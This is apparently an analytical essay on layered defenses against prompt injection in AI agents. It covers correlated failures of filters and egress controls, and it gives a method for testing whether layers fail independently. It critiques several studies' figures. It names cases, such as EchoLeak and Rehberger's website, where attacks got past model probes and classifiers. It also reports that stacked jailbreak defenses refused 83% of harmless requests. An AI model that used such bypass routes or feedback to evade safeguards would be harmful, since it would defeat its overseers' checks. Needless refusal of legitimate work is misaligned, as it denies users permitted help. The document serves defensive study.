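Littlewood and Strigini disagree with the general form of this objection. An attacker acts deliberately, but the defender still doesn't know which attack will come next, so it makes sense to reason about probabilities. In their example of the internet's 13 root name servers, an intruder who has to guess a separate password for each server must do 13 times the work. If all the servers share a software flaw, breaking into 13 takes little more effort than breaking into one. Whether redundancy helps therefore depends on the attack and on how the copies differ.

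Willison's objection is strongest against stacks of similar layers, such as Yang's judges. EchoLeak supports it too, because researchers with time to study each layer bypassed even layers with different weaknesses. But removing the ability to send data out is difficult in practice. Superhuman, Salesforce and Anthropic all restricted outgoing traffic but left a permitted route that attackers could use. A second layer helps against such mistakes, especially when the attacker gets few tries and little feedback.

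Developers can make testing harder for attackers by not revealing which layer blocked a request, though this also makes problems harder for legitimate users to diagnose. The warnings that GitHub's firewall leaves in pull requests help a project's owner, but in a public project an attacker could read them too.

AI companies publish layered designs. OpenAI backs up ChatGPT's safety training with Safe Url. It also sandboxes the small applications that ChatGPT builds in Canvas, and the sandbox can detect unexpected communications and ask for consent. Anthropic combines model training with its probes, its classifier on outgoing actions and, in some products, a sandbox.

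OpenAI's two layers are fairly different from each other, because Safe Url checks whether an address was already public, and a persuasive email can't change that. Anthropic's probes and outgoing classifier are more alike, since both have to detect something suspicious, and Rehberger's website got past both. A sandbox doesn't depend on detecting anything suspicious.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the figure that would show how much the egress layer adds. OpenAI would need to report the share of attacks that Safe Url stops after they have manipulated the model. Anthropic's comparisons with and without probes come closer, but they measure how a filter combines with a model's own resistance, not with an egress control.

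### Testing each layer on and off

A developer can test for independence by measuring leaks with no defense, with the filter alone, with the egress control alone and with both. Call these rates *L*<sub>0</sub>, *L*<sub>F</sub>, *L*<sub>E</sub> and *L*<sub>FE</sub>. If the failures are independent,

*L*<sub>FE</sub> / *L*<sub>0</sub> = (*L*<sub>F</sub> / *L*<sub>0</sub>) × (*L*<sub>E</sub> / *L*<sub>0</sub>).

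Dividing by *L*<sub>0</sub> removes the attacks that fail even against an undefended agent. A higher rate than the equation predicts means the layers tend to miss the same attacks.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran all four conditions, but their sanitizer stopped every attack in that test, with or without the minimizer, so their figures don't measure how the minimizer would perform when the sanitizer failed. Lan and colleagues tested only one combination, which paired two kinds of model hardening, so their results don't answer the question either.

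*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) has the same problem. Attacks succeeded up to 30% of the time without a defense, but none succeeded against any defended configuration over 400 evaluations. The attacks were too weak to show any difference between the defended configurations.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a clearer example. It reports tests of a filter on the model's output, both alone and combined with all the other defenses. Three runs of each setup produced no leaks in a reported 15,000 attacks, although six runs of the stated 5,000 would make 30,000. With the other defenses in place but the output filter removed, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The output filter alone was therefore enough to stop these attacks. The full combination's perfect score is no evidence that the layers fail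 independently, because no attack got past the filter to test the others.

Even if each layer sometimes fails alone, a test of both together can record no leaks by luck. With the earlier miss rates of 10% and 5%, a test of 100 attacks would have a 61% chance of recording no leaks if the layers failed independently. If their failures had a correlation of 0.3, the true leak rate would be five times higher, but the test would still have an 8% chance of recording none. A result of "all defenses combined, zero leaks" is therefore consistent with both cases unless the test is much larger.

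A score above zero can also mislead. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) combined a filter on users' input, rules about which instructions take priority, and a check on the answer. Across GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, this cut the attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. The best single-layer alternative left it at 38.6%, so combining layers clearly helped.

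Ahmed and colleagues also report that the combined effect exceeds the sum of the layers' individual contributions. Independent layers can produce the same pattern. Three independent layers that each let through 54% of attacks would also reduce attack success from 71.4% to 11.3%, a fall of 60 points. Removing any one of them would raise it by only about 10 points. Measured by that rise, the three layers' contributions add up to about 29 points, far less than their combined effect. The layers in the experiment also share information, because the input filter passes its warnings to the final check.

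The most useful figure is how often the last layer stops attacks that got past the others. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a check on the model's response stopped about 60% of the attacks that had got past both a content filter and a set of guardrails. The content filter cut the success of the simplest attacks by 78% but that of the most sophisticated by only 42%, and this kind of difference in difficulty makes layers fail together.

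*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven jailbreak defenses together and compared the results with predictions from testing each one separately. Wherever the data were precise enough to judge, more attacks got through than predicted. The combined defenses also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. A developer who overestimates the security benefit of an extra layer may therefore also underestimate how much legitimate work it blocks.

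To learn more from each attack, a developer can run both layers without letting them block anything. In a test network with fake data, the filter records whether it would have removed the injection, and the egress control records whether it would have stopped the resulting call. The developer can then take the attacks that the model obeyed and the filter missed, and calculate the fraction that the egress control missed too. The attacker has to adapt to both layers, because attacks designed only to beat the filter may send their data to an obviously forbidden host. But the attacker should see only what a real one would see, since feedback about each layer can cut a search from 10,000 tries to 200.
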